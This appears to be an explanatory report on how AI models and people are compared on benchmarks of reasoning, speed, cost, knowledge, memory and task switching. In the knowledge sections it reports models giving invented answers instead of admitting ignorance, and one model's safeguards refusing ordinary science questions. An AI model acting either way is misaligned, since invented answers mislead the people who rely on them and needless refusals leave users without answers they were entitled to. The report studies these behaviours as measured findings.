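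None of these averages gives a percentile. Each person attempted about 33 grids out of 1,848, so nobody took the test that the models took. To calculate one, evaluators would need to have people complete the same 120 tasks or use a statistical model to estimate each person's ability from the tasks they saw.

The high scores show that the leading models solve unseen puzzles of a familiar type more reliably than the average tester, but not that models are better than people at every kind of new problem. ARC-AGI-2 gives models the grids as numbers and people the grids as pictures, so each side gets the format that suited it in the matrix study. The human testers had no prior training, whereas ARC Prize suspects that developers have trained models on many similar tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is stronger evidence about new problems because its games are unfamiliar.

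### Response time and parallel copies

Psychologists measure processing speed with simple timed tasks, such as crossing out every 7 on a page of digits. *A Definition of AGI* lists ten kinds of speed, including reading, writing, reacting to a signal and moving a pointer. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both earned 3 out of 10 points for speed, although GPT-4 scored 0 for reasoning and GPT-5 scored 7. The reasoning score is broader than raw capacity, since it includes understanding other minds and adapting to hidden rules, but the contrast still shows that a model's reasoning is a poor guide to its speed.

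A model's response time depends on its software and settings as well as its hardware. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC-AGI-3 took less than a third as long when the harness kept the model's reasoning between moves. Frieder sped up a model by adding a small helper that drafts the next words for the main model to check.

Running copies in parallel makes a system faster on a batch of tasks but not on a single one. Suppose a system needs an hour for each puzzle. If it runs 60 copies at once, it finishes 60 puzzles in an hour, while a person who spends 2.3 minutes on each, the median time in Chollet and colleagues' study, finishes 26. The system is faster on a batch of 60, but the person solves a single puzzle 26 times as fast. Copies don't help much in a conversation either, because each reply depends on the one before.

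Running several copies of a model can also make a system more accurate. If each copy has an independent 50% chance of solving a puzzle, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. The system still needs a way to recognise the right answer, and copies of one model tend to fail on the same puzzles, so the real gain is smaller. In Frieder's system for ARC-AGI-2, several agents work separately, and then a refiner inspects and revises their answers. Because the system's score comes from a team of agents, the fairest comparison is with a group of people who can check each other's work.

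### What a correct answer costs

ARC Prize reports the cost of each result because it considers cost the most direct way to compare the efficiency of people and machines, according to its *ARC-AGI-2* page. When the benchmark appeared, the foundation reported that people averaged 60% at $17 per task, according to Johnivan's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’* (2025). The forum post gives GPT-5.2 a score of 52.9% at $1.90 per task. By these figures, the model came fairly close to the human average for about a ninth of the price.

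Most of the human fee pays for people's time. ARC Prize also prices the brain's energy as electricity, assuming 20 watts and $0.20 per kilowatt-hour. At that rate, 2.3 minutes of thinking costs about 0.015 cents, and GPT-5.2's attempt costs about 12,000 times as much. The comparison is uneven because the model's price also covers chips, buildings and the provider's profit. An employer would compare that price with a wage, because hiring a person means paying for their time. A comparison of efficiency would use the amount of energy the brain and the model each consume.

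Evaluators can keep cost from distorting a verdict by setting a budget before the test. In late 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3 became the first system to pass the nominal human baseline on ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2. It scored 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task and 76% at about $200. With a limit of $17 per task, neither result would have counted. A budget can also separate models with equal scores. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its Intelligence Index, but they cost $3.26 and $7.63 per task, respectively. With a limit of $5, only GPT-6 Astra's score would have counted.

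## Measuring accessible knowledge

A mind can know a fact in several ways, and no single test measures them all. This makes knowledge harder to measure than it may seem, even though a test needs only questions and an answer key.

| Kind of knowledge | Test that measures it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | Questions with hints or a choice of answers | Someone names Canberra as Australia's capital only after hearing "Can" |
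| Retrievable | Closed-book questions | They name Canberra unaided |
| Available to look up | Open-book questions | They find Canberra in an atlas |
| Newly learned and kept | Delayed recall | They hear a colleague's name on Monday and remember it on Friday |

Accessible knowledge is knowledge that a person or model can retrieve, so closed-book questions measure it most directly. Multiple-choice tests are more lenient, because people and models can recognise answers they could not produce.

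### Missing facts and failed retrieval

If a model can't name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) separated the two cases for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave a model the passage that leads up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and had it finish the sentence or answer a question. To test retrieval, they asked four questions without the passage. Two followed the order of the text (where did Oasis first play?) and two reversed it (which band first played at the Boardwalk club?).

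The leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of them when they had to answer immediately, but only 11–12% when they could reason first.

The scoring rules exaggerate the gap between storage and retrieval. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if it passed all four questions. A model with a 90% chance of passing each task or question, independently of the others, would appear to have stored 99% of the facts but to know only 66%. Some of the gap is real, though, because GPT-5 recalled only 82.9% of its stored facts even on the questions that followed the order of the text.

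Retrieval was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited. Of the facts it had stored, it could immediately recall 84.6% from the most visited pages but only 63.3% from the least visited. Most models also did worse on reversed questions, except in multiple-choice form, so they could recognise answers they couldn't produce.

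When models could reason before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the stored facts they had previously failed to recall, but got only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Reasoning therefore seems to help mainly by retrieving stored facts, much as a person may recall a name by thinking about where they heard it. People taking a quiz can pause to think, so a fair comparison should let the model do so too.

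Hints give similar evidence. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested 16 open models on trivia and gave them the first token of the right answer, which can be anything from a letter to a whole word. The hint corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors. Larger models made fewer errors, but the hint corrected a similar share of errors in all but the weakest models.

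A hint also narrows the possible answers, so some of the corrections may be good guesses. To check, Sok and colleagues compared right and wrong beginnings that the model had rated equally likely. The models continued the right ones more confidently, which suggests that they recognised them. Yet the models gained little when they had to search for the right beginning themselves, because they ranked their own wrong beginning higher. An answer that comes only after a hint, like a name on the tip of the tongue, doesn't count as accessible knowledge.

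Some apparent gaps in knowledge come from the grading. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) examined 300 trivia questions on which a model's answers were marked correct before further training and incorrect afterwards. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer failed only because it was too wordy or in the wrong format for a grader that required an exact match. Adding four sample answers to the prompt recovered 90% of the lost answers. A human baseline would need the same care, since a strict grader would also reject "I think it's Canberra" from a person.

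### Guesses, blanks and invented answers

Suppose a model answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. A person gets 50 right and 15 wrong, and leaves 35 blank. The model wins on accuracy, 60 to 50. If each wrong answer loses a point, the person wins, 35 to 20. They tie at 44 when the penalty is 0.4 points, and the person wins at any higher penalty.

Both results may reflect the instructions more than each side's knowledge. If the person had been told that wrong answers carried no penalty, they would have guessed at the 35 blanks. With 12 correct guesses, they would have won on accuracy, 62 to 60. If the model had been told that wrong answers lost a point, it could have skipped the 40 questions on which its confidence was lowest. If 10 of its answers to those were right and 30 wrong, skipping them would leave it with 50 right and 10 wrong, and it would win on right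 minus wrong, 40 to 35. Evaluators therefore need to tell both sides the scoring rule in advance. With a penalty of one point, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, apply this penalty to 6,000 closed-book questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. They aimed for questions that only an expert could answer, and they tell models to answer only when confident. The score is

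score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.1 answered 36%. But GPT-5 gave wrong answers to about 49% and Claude Opus 4.1 to about 31%, so GPT-5 scored about −10 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 4.8.

Only three of the 36 models scored above zero. As Jackson and colleagues point out, a model that declined every question would have come fourth. A person who knew none of the answers and left the test blank would also have come fourth, ahead of GPT-5. A score of right answers minus wrong ones measures knowledge together with metacognition, the ability to judge what one knows. To compare knowledge alone, evaluators should report right, wrong and blank answers separately.

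Models have improved a lot since then. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, removed questions that had become too easy. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 gets 79% right on the harder version and scores 67, so it gets about 12% wrong. Memorisation is unlikely to explain such scores, since the 86 models tested when the update launched did almost equally well on the published and unpublished questions.

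When Claude Fable 5.2 doesn't answer a question correctly, it still gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Gemini 4 Carbon does this only 4% of the time. These invented answers are called hallucinations. A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much. The rate for LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is only 8%.

More knowledge doesn't always bring a higher score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that Claude Fable 5.1 scored the same as Claude Fable 5. The newer model got more answers right, but when it didn't get the right answer, it gave a wrong one 72.6% of the time, up from 63.6%.

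### One person or a panel of specialists

People specialise, so a model can know more than any individual but less than a group of experts who each answer in their own field. Human scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, illustrate this. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* reports scores of 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled people from other fields, even with web access. insidejob.pages.dev's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) reports 69.7% for experts. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%.

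If the questions were divided equally among the three sciences, a chemist who got 70% right in chemistry and 34% in the other two would average 46%, while a panel with one such expert in each science would score 70%. GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%.

Claude Fable 5's score depends on how evaluators treat refusals. The model's safeguards block some scientific questions, which another model, Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in its place. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation company Vals AI measured 93.18% with this substitute and 55.56% when refusals counted as wrong. At 55.56%, the model would score above the chemist and below the panel. A refusal fails someone who needs the answer, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge.

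The human scores also depend on how the makers chose the questions. A question entered the Diamond set only if both experts who checked it got it right and most non-experts got it wrong. Those experts would therefore score 100% on the set, so the published 65% to 70% must come from other experts or from a wider set of questions.

No person could expect to do well on all of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions. One is to translate a Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone, and another is to say how many paired tendons a particular hummingbird bone supports. Steel.dev's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists the human score as not available.

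If the exam had 100 equally large subjects, and a specialist got 80% right in one and 2% in each of the others, that specialist would score just under 3% overall. A panel of 100 such specialists, one for each subject, would score 80%. Claude Fable 5.1, which scores 60.9% without tools, would be far above the individual and well below the panel. The human-normed knowledge scale can't be used to decide whether the individual or the panel is the right comparison, because it rates questions rather than people.

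A test of whether a machine knows more than a person should compare it with one individual. *A Definition of AGI* does this, judging models against one well-educated adult rather than everyone's combined knowledge. A company deciding whether to replace a team of specialists needs a comparison with a panel of specialists instead. Both comparisons leave out much of what an individual knows, such as which neighbour has the spare key. No public test covers such things, and models can't have read about most of them.

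### Closed-book and open-book exams

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, report that the exam's makers tried every question on leading models and rejected any the models could answer. Early scores were therefore low by design. GPT-4o got 2.7% and o1 got 8%, but by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 38.3%.

Riemer and Peter took the rise to mean only that models had become better at this kind of question. Training for the exam may well have contributed, but it can't fully explain the rise, because scores also rose steeply on AA-Omniscience, including on its unpublished questions.

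Developers usually report one score with tools and one without. Vellum lists Anthropic's figures for three models, and *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page on Claude Mythos Preview's evaluation, lists those for a fourth.

| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% |

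Claude Mythos Preview could search the web and run code, so the score with tools measures both what a model knows and how well it does research. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam, and a second model checked the transcripts for leaked answers. Tools also narrow the differences between models. Claude Fable 5.1 leads Claude Opus 5 by 4.3 points without tools and by 1.4 points with them.

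People and models that can look things up still need stored knowledge, because they have to know what to look for. The non-experts who took GPQA could use the web but got only about a third of the questions right. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked about MCP, a standard for connecting models to software, and searches for "Multi Client Persistence" instead of "Model Context Protocol".

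Errors in the answer key limit how high anyone can score. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and found that 16 of the official answers were wrong or physically impossible. Someone who answered all 99 correctly would score at most 84%. The error rate may differ in other subjects, but perfect experts would probably score below 100% on the whole exam.

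### Knowledge in place of reasoning

Someone who remembers that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't have to work it out. Test-takers who have seen the method for solving a harder problem can likewise recall it instead of working it out, and their scores will then overstate how well they reason.

Crystallised intelligence and capacity for thought can be separated fairly precisely in AI systems. Crystallised intelligence is what a system achieves with very little thinking, for example when a trained network produces an answer in a single pass. Capacity for thought is the computing power available for working through a problem and the methods for using it. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players, had both. Its network proposed good moves in a single pass, and a search then explored where they might lead.

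Suppose a test has 100 reasoning problems. A model has already learned how to solve 50 of them and works out 15 of the other 50. A person has already learned how to solve 10 and works out 45 of the other 90. The model scores higher, 65 to 55, but it solves only 30% of the problems that are new to it, while the person solves 50%. These percentages are the relevant comparison for raw capacity, though the total may be the better guide to performance in ordinary work, where most problems resemble earlier ones.

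Calderon and colleagues found that thinking considerably raised models' scores even on questions that required no reasoning, because it helped the models retrieve facts. Evaluators therefore cannot isolate reasoning by comparing a model's scores with and without time to think, since the difference would include some gains from retrieval. Problems that are new to both people and models, such as the games in ARC-AGI-3, are a better test of reasoning.

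Humanity's Last Exam tests both depth of reasoning and breadth of knowledge, according to Scale AI, which co-developed it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* started with 144 physics questions that had short exact answers and removed 45 that didn't require several steps of physical reasoning, including questions of pure recall. By that count, about a third of the questions would reveal little about a model's reasoning, and the rest would understate the knowledge of a model that reasons poorly.

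The exam's subject scores don't separate the abilities either. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, analysed the answers of 29 models and found one dominant general factor. The subject labels explained only 3.5% of the variation in the main patterns of answers. A high chemistry score is therefore weak evidence that a model knows chemistry in particular. Artificial Analysis now offers a revised set of 1,000 questions, half on knowledge and half on reasoning, which should make the two easier to tell apart.

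### Learning that lasts

A person who learns a colleague's name on Monday usually still knows it on Friday. But a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so the model loses what a user tells it once the conversation leaves its context window, unless software saves the information. Closed-book exams can't detect this weakness because their questions cover facts available during training. For example, fewer than 2% of the original AA-Omniscience questions concern information that first became public in 2025.

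Delayed recall tests whether a system can store new memories. *A Definition of AGI* gave GPT-5 a zero for this ability. Its tasks include retelling the gist of a story and applying a user's correction later without a reminder. In a simple version, an evaluator could tell a new employee and a model on Monday that invoices over £500 need two signatures. On Friday, the evaluator would give each an invoice for £600 and see whether they ask for the second signature.

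By 2026, developers were giving models files for keeping notes between sessions. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, it reported tests on *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which players build a deck as they go. Access to the files improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as it improved Claude Opus 4.8's, and Fable 5 reached the final act three times as often. The larger gain suggests that models are getting better at deciding what to write down and at using it later. But Anthropic's summary gives only ratios between the two models, so it doesn't show how much either remembered or how they would compare with a person who had played as often.

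The result of a comparison can depend on whether notes count as learning. Suppose an evaluator teaches a person and a model 20 office rules and tests both a week later. The person gets 12 right from memory and 19 with a notebook, while the model gets none right without its files and 18 with them. The person wins if neither has notes, and wins narrowly if both do, but the model wins if only it has notes. A company that uses the model with its files will care about its score of 18. Evaluators comparing minds should report scores both with and without notes, because reading a note is closer to looking something up than to remembering it.

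Researchers are also trying to store new facts in a model's parameters. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) tested one method on five open models, using 32 facts from conversations for each. The models failed on 59 of the 160 facts. In 44 of these cases, the method had not stored the right information, and in the other 15, the model failed to recall it. Storage was the more common point of failure with this method, whereas leading models mostly fail at retrieving facts from training.

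## Measuring how well a system switches tasks and rules

People and models also need to stop using what they know when it no longer applies. Tests of this ability measure at least three different things, and a model could do well on one and badly on another.

Sometimes people get a clear signal to switch between rules they already know, as when a bilingual receptionist recognizes from a caller's greeting which language to use. Without a signal, they have to notice that the old rule no longer works, as a commuter does on finding the platform empty because the usual train has stopped running. Other changes, such as moving abroad, require people to learn new rules as well as drop old ones. The games in ARC-AGI-3 test this kind of adaptation, but their scores also depend heavily on reasoning, so they can't measure switching on its own.

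### Switch cost in people and machines

In a typical experiment on switching between known tasks, people see a digit in a coloured frame. If the frame is blue, they judge whether the digit is odd or even, and if the frame is red, whether it is greater than five. They answer more slowly and make more errors just after the task changes than when it repeats. Psychologists call this difference the switch cost. Extra time to prepare reduces the cost but usually doesn't remove it.

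A model's response time depends heavily on its hardware and settings, so researchers measure how much accuracy it loses after a switch. This makes comparisons with people harder, because people can often avoid errors by slowing down. Suppose a person gets 97% right on both repeated and switched tasks but takes a third longer on the switched ones, while a model drops from 97% to 94%. Evaluators who compare only accuracy would find a switch cost in the model but not in the person. If a model reasons in writing, they could also count the words it produces before it answers, as a rough counterpart to a person's thinking time.

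Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure what they call task interference, the loss of accuracy when a model switches tasks, in *LLM Task Interference*. They showed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models six solved examples of one task, then asked a question from another. They compared the models' accuracy with their accuracy on the question alone. After six news summaries, accuracy on abstract algebra fell by 8% for GPT-4 and by 23% for Mistral-7B, one of the open models. But after six film reviews labelled as positive or negative, Mistral-7B's accuracy on algebra rose by 12%.

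That last result counts as a switch cost only when compared with the model's accuracy after algebra examples. Mistral-7B did better after film reviews than with no examples, but six algebra examples raised its accuracy more, by 33%.

| Examples before the algebra question | Change from no examples | Change from algebra examples |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | −23% | −42% |
| Film reviews | +12% | −16% |

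Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026), in *Multimodal Task Interference*, use the baseline in the last column:

switch cost = 100 × (score after another task − score after the same task) / score after the same task

This is closer to the human experiments, which compare switched tasks with repeated ones. But examples of the same task also teach a model how to answer, so part of the measured loss after a switch arises because the model hasn't seen those examples. People in switching experiments normally practise both tasks beforehand, so a closer equivalent for models would include examples of both tasks in every conversation and vary only which task came last.

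Kawarada and colleagues tested four models that can read text and pictures. After three examples, GPT-4.1-mini lost 30% of its score when it moved from text tasks to picture tasks, but only 3% in the other direction. The three open models lost between 16% and 40% in the first direction and at most 6% in the other. Moving between reasoning and non-reasoning tasks made no clear difference.

GPT-4.1-mini's largest loss, 63%, came when short questions about pictures followed multiple-choice mathematics. Format may explain some of this loss. The picture questions call for an answer of a word or two, but a model that has just seen several multiple-choice answers may keep using that format even if it recognises the object. That would be a failure to switch, but it wouldn't show that the model had become worse at reading pictures.

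### Instructions that change during a conversation

Users often change their minds partway through a task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested how well eight models keep track of which instructions still apply. In one example, a user is buying four bags for $300 in total and then suggests buying two instead. The right answer becomes $150 if the user confirms the change, but stays $300 if the user drops the idea. A flexible system therefore has to adopt accepted changes and ignore rejected ones.

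The researchers built four versions of each of 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and the use of software tools.

| What happens during the conversation | Tasks solved, average of eight models |
|---|---|
| The user proposes no change | 55.4% |
| The user clarifies a detail but changes nothing | 51.0% |
| The user proposes a change and accepts it | 49.9% |
| The user proposes a change and rejects it | 47.4% |

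Models scored 5.6 percentage points lower after an accepted change than in the uninterrupted conversation, and 8.1 points lower after a rejected one. Most of the drop after an accepted change came from the extra conversation, since a clarification that changed nothing lowered scores by 4.4 points. Compared with that clarification, the accepted change lowered scores by only 1.1 points and the rejected one by 3.6. Still, many of the new errors contained details that the user had replaced or rejected, which shows that models do carry over old instructions.

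Even without any change, the models solved 55% of tasks when the details arrived over several messages and 92% when one message contained everything. An evaluator who compared a changed conversation with a single complete message would blame switching for a loss that comes mostly from the length of the conversation.

Models also differ in how much accuracy they lose. Claude Sonnet 5 solved 61% of all the tasks when the user proposed no change, 62% after an accepted change and 58% after a rejected one. Accepted changes therefore didn't lower its accuracy. There are no human scores for these conversations or for the tests of task interference, so we don't know whether people would lose more accuracy or less.

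### How the card-sorting test works

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which psychologists have used since the 1940s, measures how well people notice an unannounced change of rule. Suppose four cards on a table show one red triangle, two green stars, three yellow crosses and four blue circles. The player has to match a card with three green triangles to one of the four. This card matches the first in shape, the second in colour and the third in number. The examiner has chosen colour as the rule, but tells the player only whether each match is correct.

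The player tries the red triangle, hears "incorrect" and rules out shape. Over the next few cards, they discover that colour works and keep sorting by it. After five, eight or ten correct matches in a row, depending on the version, the examiner changes the rule to shape without saying so. The player sorts by colour once more and hears "incorrect". This error is almost unavoidable, because nothing has yet revealed the change.

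A player who keeps sorting by colour after the rule changes makes perseverative errors, a sign of rigidity. Abandoning colour while it is still correct is the opposite problem, which psychologists call failure to maintain set. Two people with the same number of errors can therefore have quite different difficulties.

### Four studies with different verdicts

Hao, Alexandre and Yu (2025), in *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility*, gave the test to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 30 healthy people aged 20 to 35. The rule changed after ten correct matches in a row, and the test ended after 64 cards. They scored each player by the number of rules completed, scaled so that five rules gave a score of 1.

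| Input and way of answering | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures, direct answer | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Text, direct answer | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Pictures, step-by-step reasoning | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Text, step-by-step reasoning | 0.92 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

People averaged 0.95, so "human-level" fairly describes the bottom row. With pictures, which the title emphasizes, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that level. In text, the models did about as well when Hao and colleagues disguised the cards as alien planetary systems, with orbits and atmospheres replacing shapes and colours. Memory of the standard wording therefore can't explain the result, although the models may still have recognised the structure of a famous test.

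de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, later retitled *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They tested six open models with 102 cards described in text, and did not let the models reason step by step. The models matched between 27% and 44% of the cards correctly, while earlier studies of people put typical accuracy at 70–80%. People also needed only about two tries to find a new rule. The models' accuracy didn't improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, and it fell over the course of the test.

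*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison, in which 120 people at two Chinese universities played 64 rounds. OpenAI's o4-mini and the three models that Hao and colleagues tested all made significantly more correct matches than people did, and DeepSeek-R1 did about as well as people. The best models came close to the ideal strategy of keeping a rule after a success and changing it after a failure.

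Haznitrama and colleagues, who also ran the box search and pattern puzzles, tested ten models from 2025 and eleven people. They required five correct matches in a row for each rule. The hard version added background colour as a fourth possible rule. People did the test both with and without a record of their earlier moves, while the models always had a record of theirs.

| Version | People, unaided | People, history shown | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Grok 4.1 Fast |
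|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, easy | 0.815 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.804 | 0.841 |
| Text, hard | 0.792 | 0.825 | 0.815 | 0.776 | 0.825 |
| Pictures, easy | 0.786 | 0.855 | 0.824 | 0.861 | 0.107 |
| Pictures, hard | 0.737 | 0.813 | 0.794 | 0.806 | 0.077 |

People averaged 0.782 unaided and 0.838 when they could see their earlier moves. On the easy text version, eight of the ten models scored between 0.76 and 0.85, close to the unaided human average for that version. On the hard picture version, four models scored above 0.7 and the other six below 0.3. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro beat unaided people on the hard picture version, but scored slightly lower than people who could see their earlier moves.

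Haznitrama and colleagues also gave the ten models a version of Gupta and colleagues' test of task interference. Scores on the two tests correlated at only 0.24. Qwen3-VL-235B outscored GLM-4.5V, another open model, after a change of task (0.94 to 0.64) but scored much lower on the easy text version of card sorting (0.23 to 0.77). Ten models are too few for a precise correlation, but such large, opposite gaps suggest that coping with an obvious change of task and detecting a hidden change of rule are different skills.

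### How the scoring affects the result

Haznitrama and colleagues score each rule by how quickly the player completes it:

score for one rule = 5 / number of guesses

A player who needs 7 guesses in total to get five correct in a row scores 5/7, or 0.71. If it takes 12 guesses, the score is 5/12, or 0.42. An unfinished rule scores zero, and the final score is the average over all the rules.

A score of 0.71 is better than it looks, because it reflects only two errors, one of which was almost unavoidable. A player who finds the first of six rules immediately and makes only one error after each of the five changes scores (1 + 5 × 0.83)/6, or 0.86. Gemini 3 Pro reached that figure on the easy picture version. The unaided human average of 0.782 is close to 0.86, so the test has little room to show that a model is much better than people, though it can show that a model is much worse.

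The same play can also score quite differently in the other studies. Suppose a player gets the first two guesses wrong on each rule and the rest right. On Haznitrama and colleagues' easy version, the player needs seven guesses for each of six rules and scores 0.71, below the average person. The player gets 30 of those 42 guesses right, or 71%, which is within the human range that de Langis and colleagues cite. In Hao and colleagues' version, the player needs 12 cards for each rule, finishes five rules in 60 cards and gets a perfect score.

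Hao and colleagues' measure also has a low ceiling. Completing a sixth rule would take 60 correct matches and at least five errors, one after each rule change, which is more than the 64 cards allow. Claude 3.5 Sonnet therefore couldn't have beaten the human average of 0.95 by more than 0.05. People and the models made similar numbers of errors. People made 9.7 on average, as did GPT-4o, while Gemini 1.5 Pro made 10.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 8.3.

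A high share of perseverative errors does not necessarily show that a player is rigid, because it can also mean that the player makes hardly any random errors. Li and colleagues found that people made more random errors than perseverative ones, while every model except DeepSeek-R1 did the reverse. But they counted the almost unavoidable error after each rule change as perseverative. In 64 rounds with a rule change after every eight correct matches, an ideal player would make about six such errors and few others. To measure rigidity, evaluators should count only the errors that follow the first "incorrect" after a rule change.

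### What explains the disagreement

Step-by-step reasoning probably explains most of the gap between the studies. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, the same three models, given the same text, scored 0.06–0.10 without reasoning and 0.92–1.00 when they could reason before answering. De Langis and colleagues didn't allow reasoning, and their models failed in much the same way as Hao and colleagues' models did without it. De Langis and colleagues' models were also weaker, which may have contributed, but size had no consistent effect. The larger version of Gemma2 got 43% right and the smaller one 27%, while the larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 did about four points worse than the smaller ones.

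De Langis and colleagues had the models answer without reasoning to match people, who take about a second to sort a card and so have little time for deliberate thought. But a person can consider the last few results in that second without writing anything down, while a language model does much of its intermediate work in the text it produces. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can switch should therefore let it reason. Scores without reasoning are still useful because some products use models that way to save time or money.

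Input format matters almost as much. With reasoning, GPT-4o scored 0.92 on text and 0.50 on pictures, and Grok 4.1 Fast's score on the easy version fell from 0.841 on text to 0.107 on pictures. Drops this large probably come from trouble reading the cards, since the rules and feedback were the same. Text is therefore a fairer test of switching for such models, though a robot that has to notice changes by looking would need to be tested with pictures.

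The choice of people matters much less. The human samples were mostly young adults, and people did fairly well whether researchers took scores from older studies or recruited new participants. Older adults or a representative sample would probably do somewhat worse, which could turn a narrow result in a model's favour, but a model that scores 0.1 would still score below them. The history of earlier moves has an effect of similar size. It raised people's average by 0.056, which is enough to reverse GPT-5's lead on all four versions but not to explain the difference between "human-level" and "well below people".

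By 2025, leading models that could reason in text sorted cards about as well as young adults, but many models did much worse with pictures or without reasoning. The test has only three or four possible rules, and players usually know that the rule may change, so it barely tests whether they notice a change they don't expect.

A model trained on human behaviour doesn't necessarily switch as people do. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested Centaur, a language model that others had trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments. On card sorting, which was not among those experiments, Centaur made many more perseverative errors than people and more often abandoned a correct rule. In another task, one of two options paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swapped after 50 rounds. In some runs, Centaur never changed its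 choice.

Yet Centaur was good at predicting people's next choices from their earlier ones. The two results are compatible because people switch rarely. If someone chooses one option 55 times and then the other 45 times, a program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice will be right on 98 of the 99 choices after the first. The same program would never switch if it played by itself. Evaluators therefore have to let a model make its own choices and respond to the outcomes, because accurate predictions of someone else's choices can hide a failure to switch.

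### When a reliable tool stops working

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts card sorting to agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. Over 90 turns, an agent uses three groups of tools, A, B and C, to arrange meetings. Each group has tools for looking up free times, but only one group works at a time. Group A works for the first 15 turns, and then only group B does. The tools' names and descriptions stay the same, so the agent can discover the change only when a call fails.

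After turn 40, Ye split each run into three versions. B kept working in the first, A started working again in the second, and C worked for the first time in the third. The table shows the share of the agent's lookups that then went to the working group, and the share of turns on which the agent completed the task.

| After turn 40 | GPT-5.5, lookups to working group | GPT-5.5, tasks completed | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, lookups to working group | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, tasks completed |
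|---|---|---|---|---|
| B keeps working | 52% | 98% | 86% | 94% |
| A works again | 52% | 100% | 53% | 75% |
| C works for the first time | 25% | 87% | 40% | 66% |

In every row, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the higher share of correct lookups, but GPT-5.5 completes more tasks. This is because GPT-5.5 usually called the working tools along with one or both of the other groups. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tended to settle on one group, and the task failed when that group was the wrong one.

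Ye's main measure, set-shifting accuracy, multiplies together the shares of correct lookups after each change. An agent that always calls the working group and one other has a share of one half each time, so it scores 0.25 after two changes and 0.125 after three, even if it completes every task. The control version, in which B keeps working, shows that a low score can be misleading. GPT-5.5's share was 52% whether B kept working or A returned, so its low share after A returned came from a habit of calling several tools, not from difficulty with the change. It had trouble only with C, the group that had never worked before. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share fell sharply after both changes, which is better evidence of a switch cost.

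Calling several tools can make sense when any of them might fail, but it takes more time and money. Whether GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro switches better therefore depends on whether the user cares more about finishing the work or avoiding wasted calls.

Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that had most recently worked and to change groups after a failure. GPT-5.5's average set-shifting accuracy rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74. Two weaker models barely improved, MiMo-V2.5 from 0.13 to 0.15 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite from 0.25 to 0.32.

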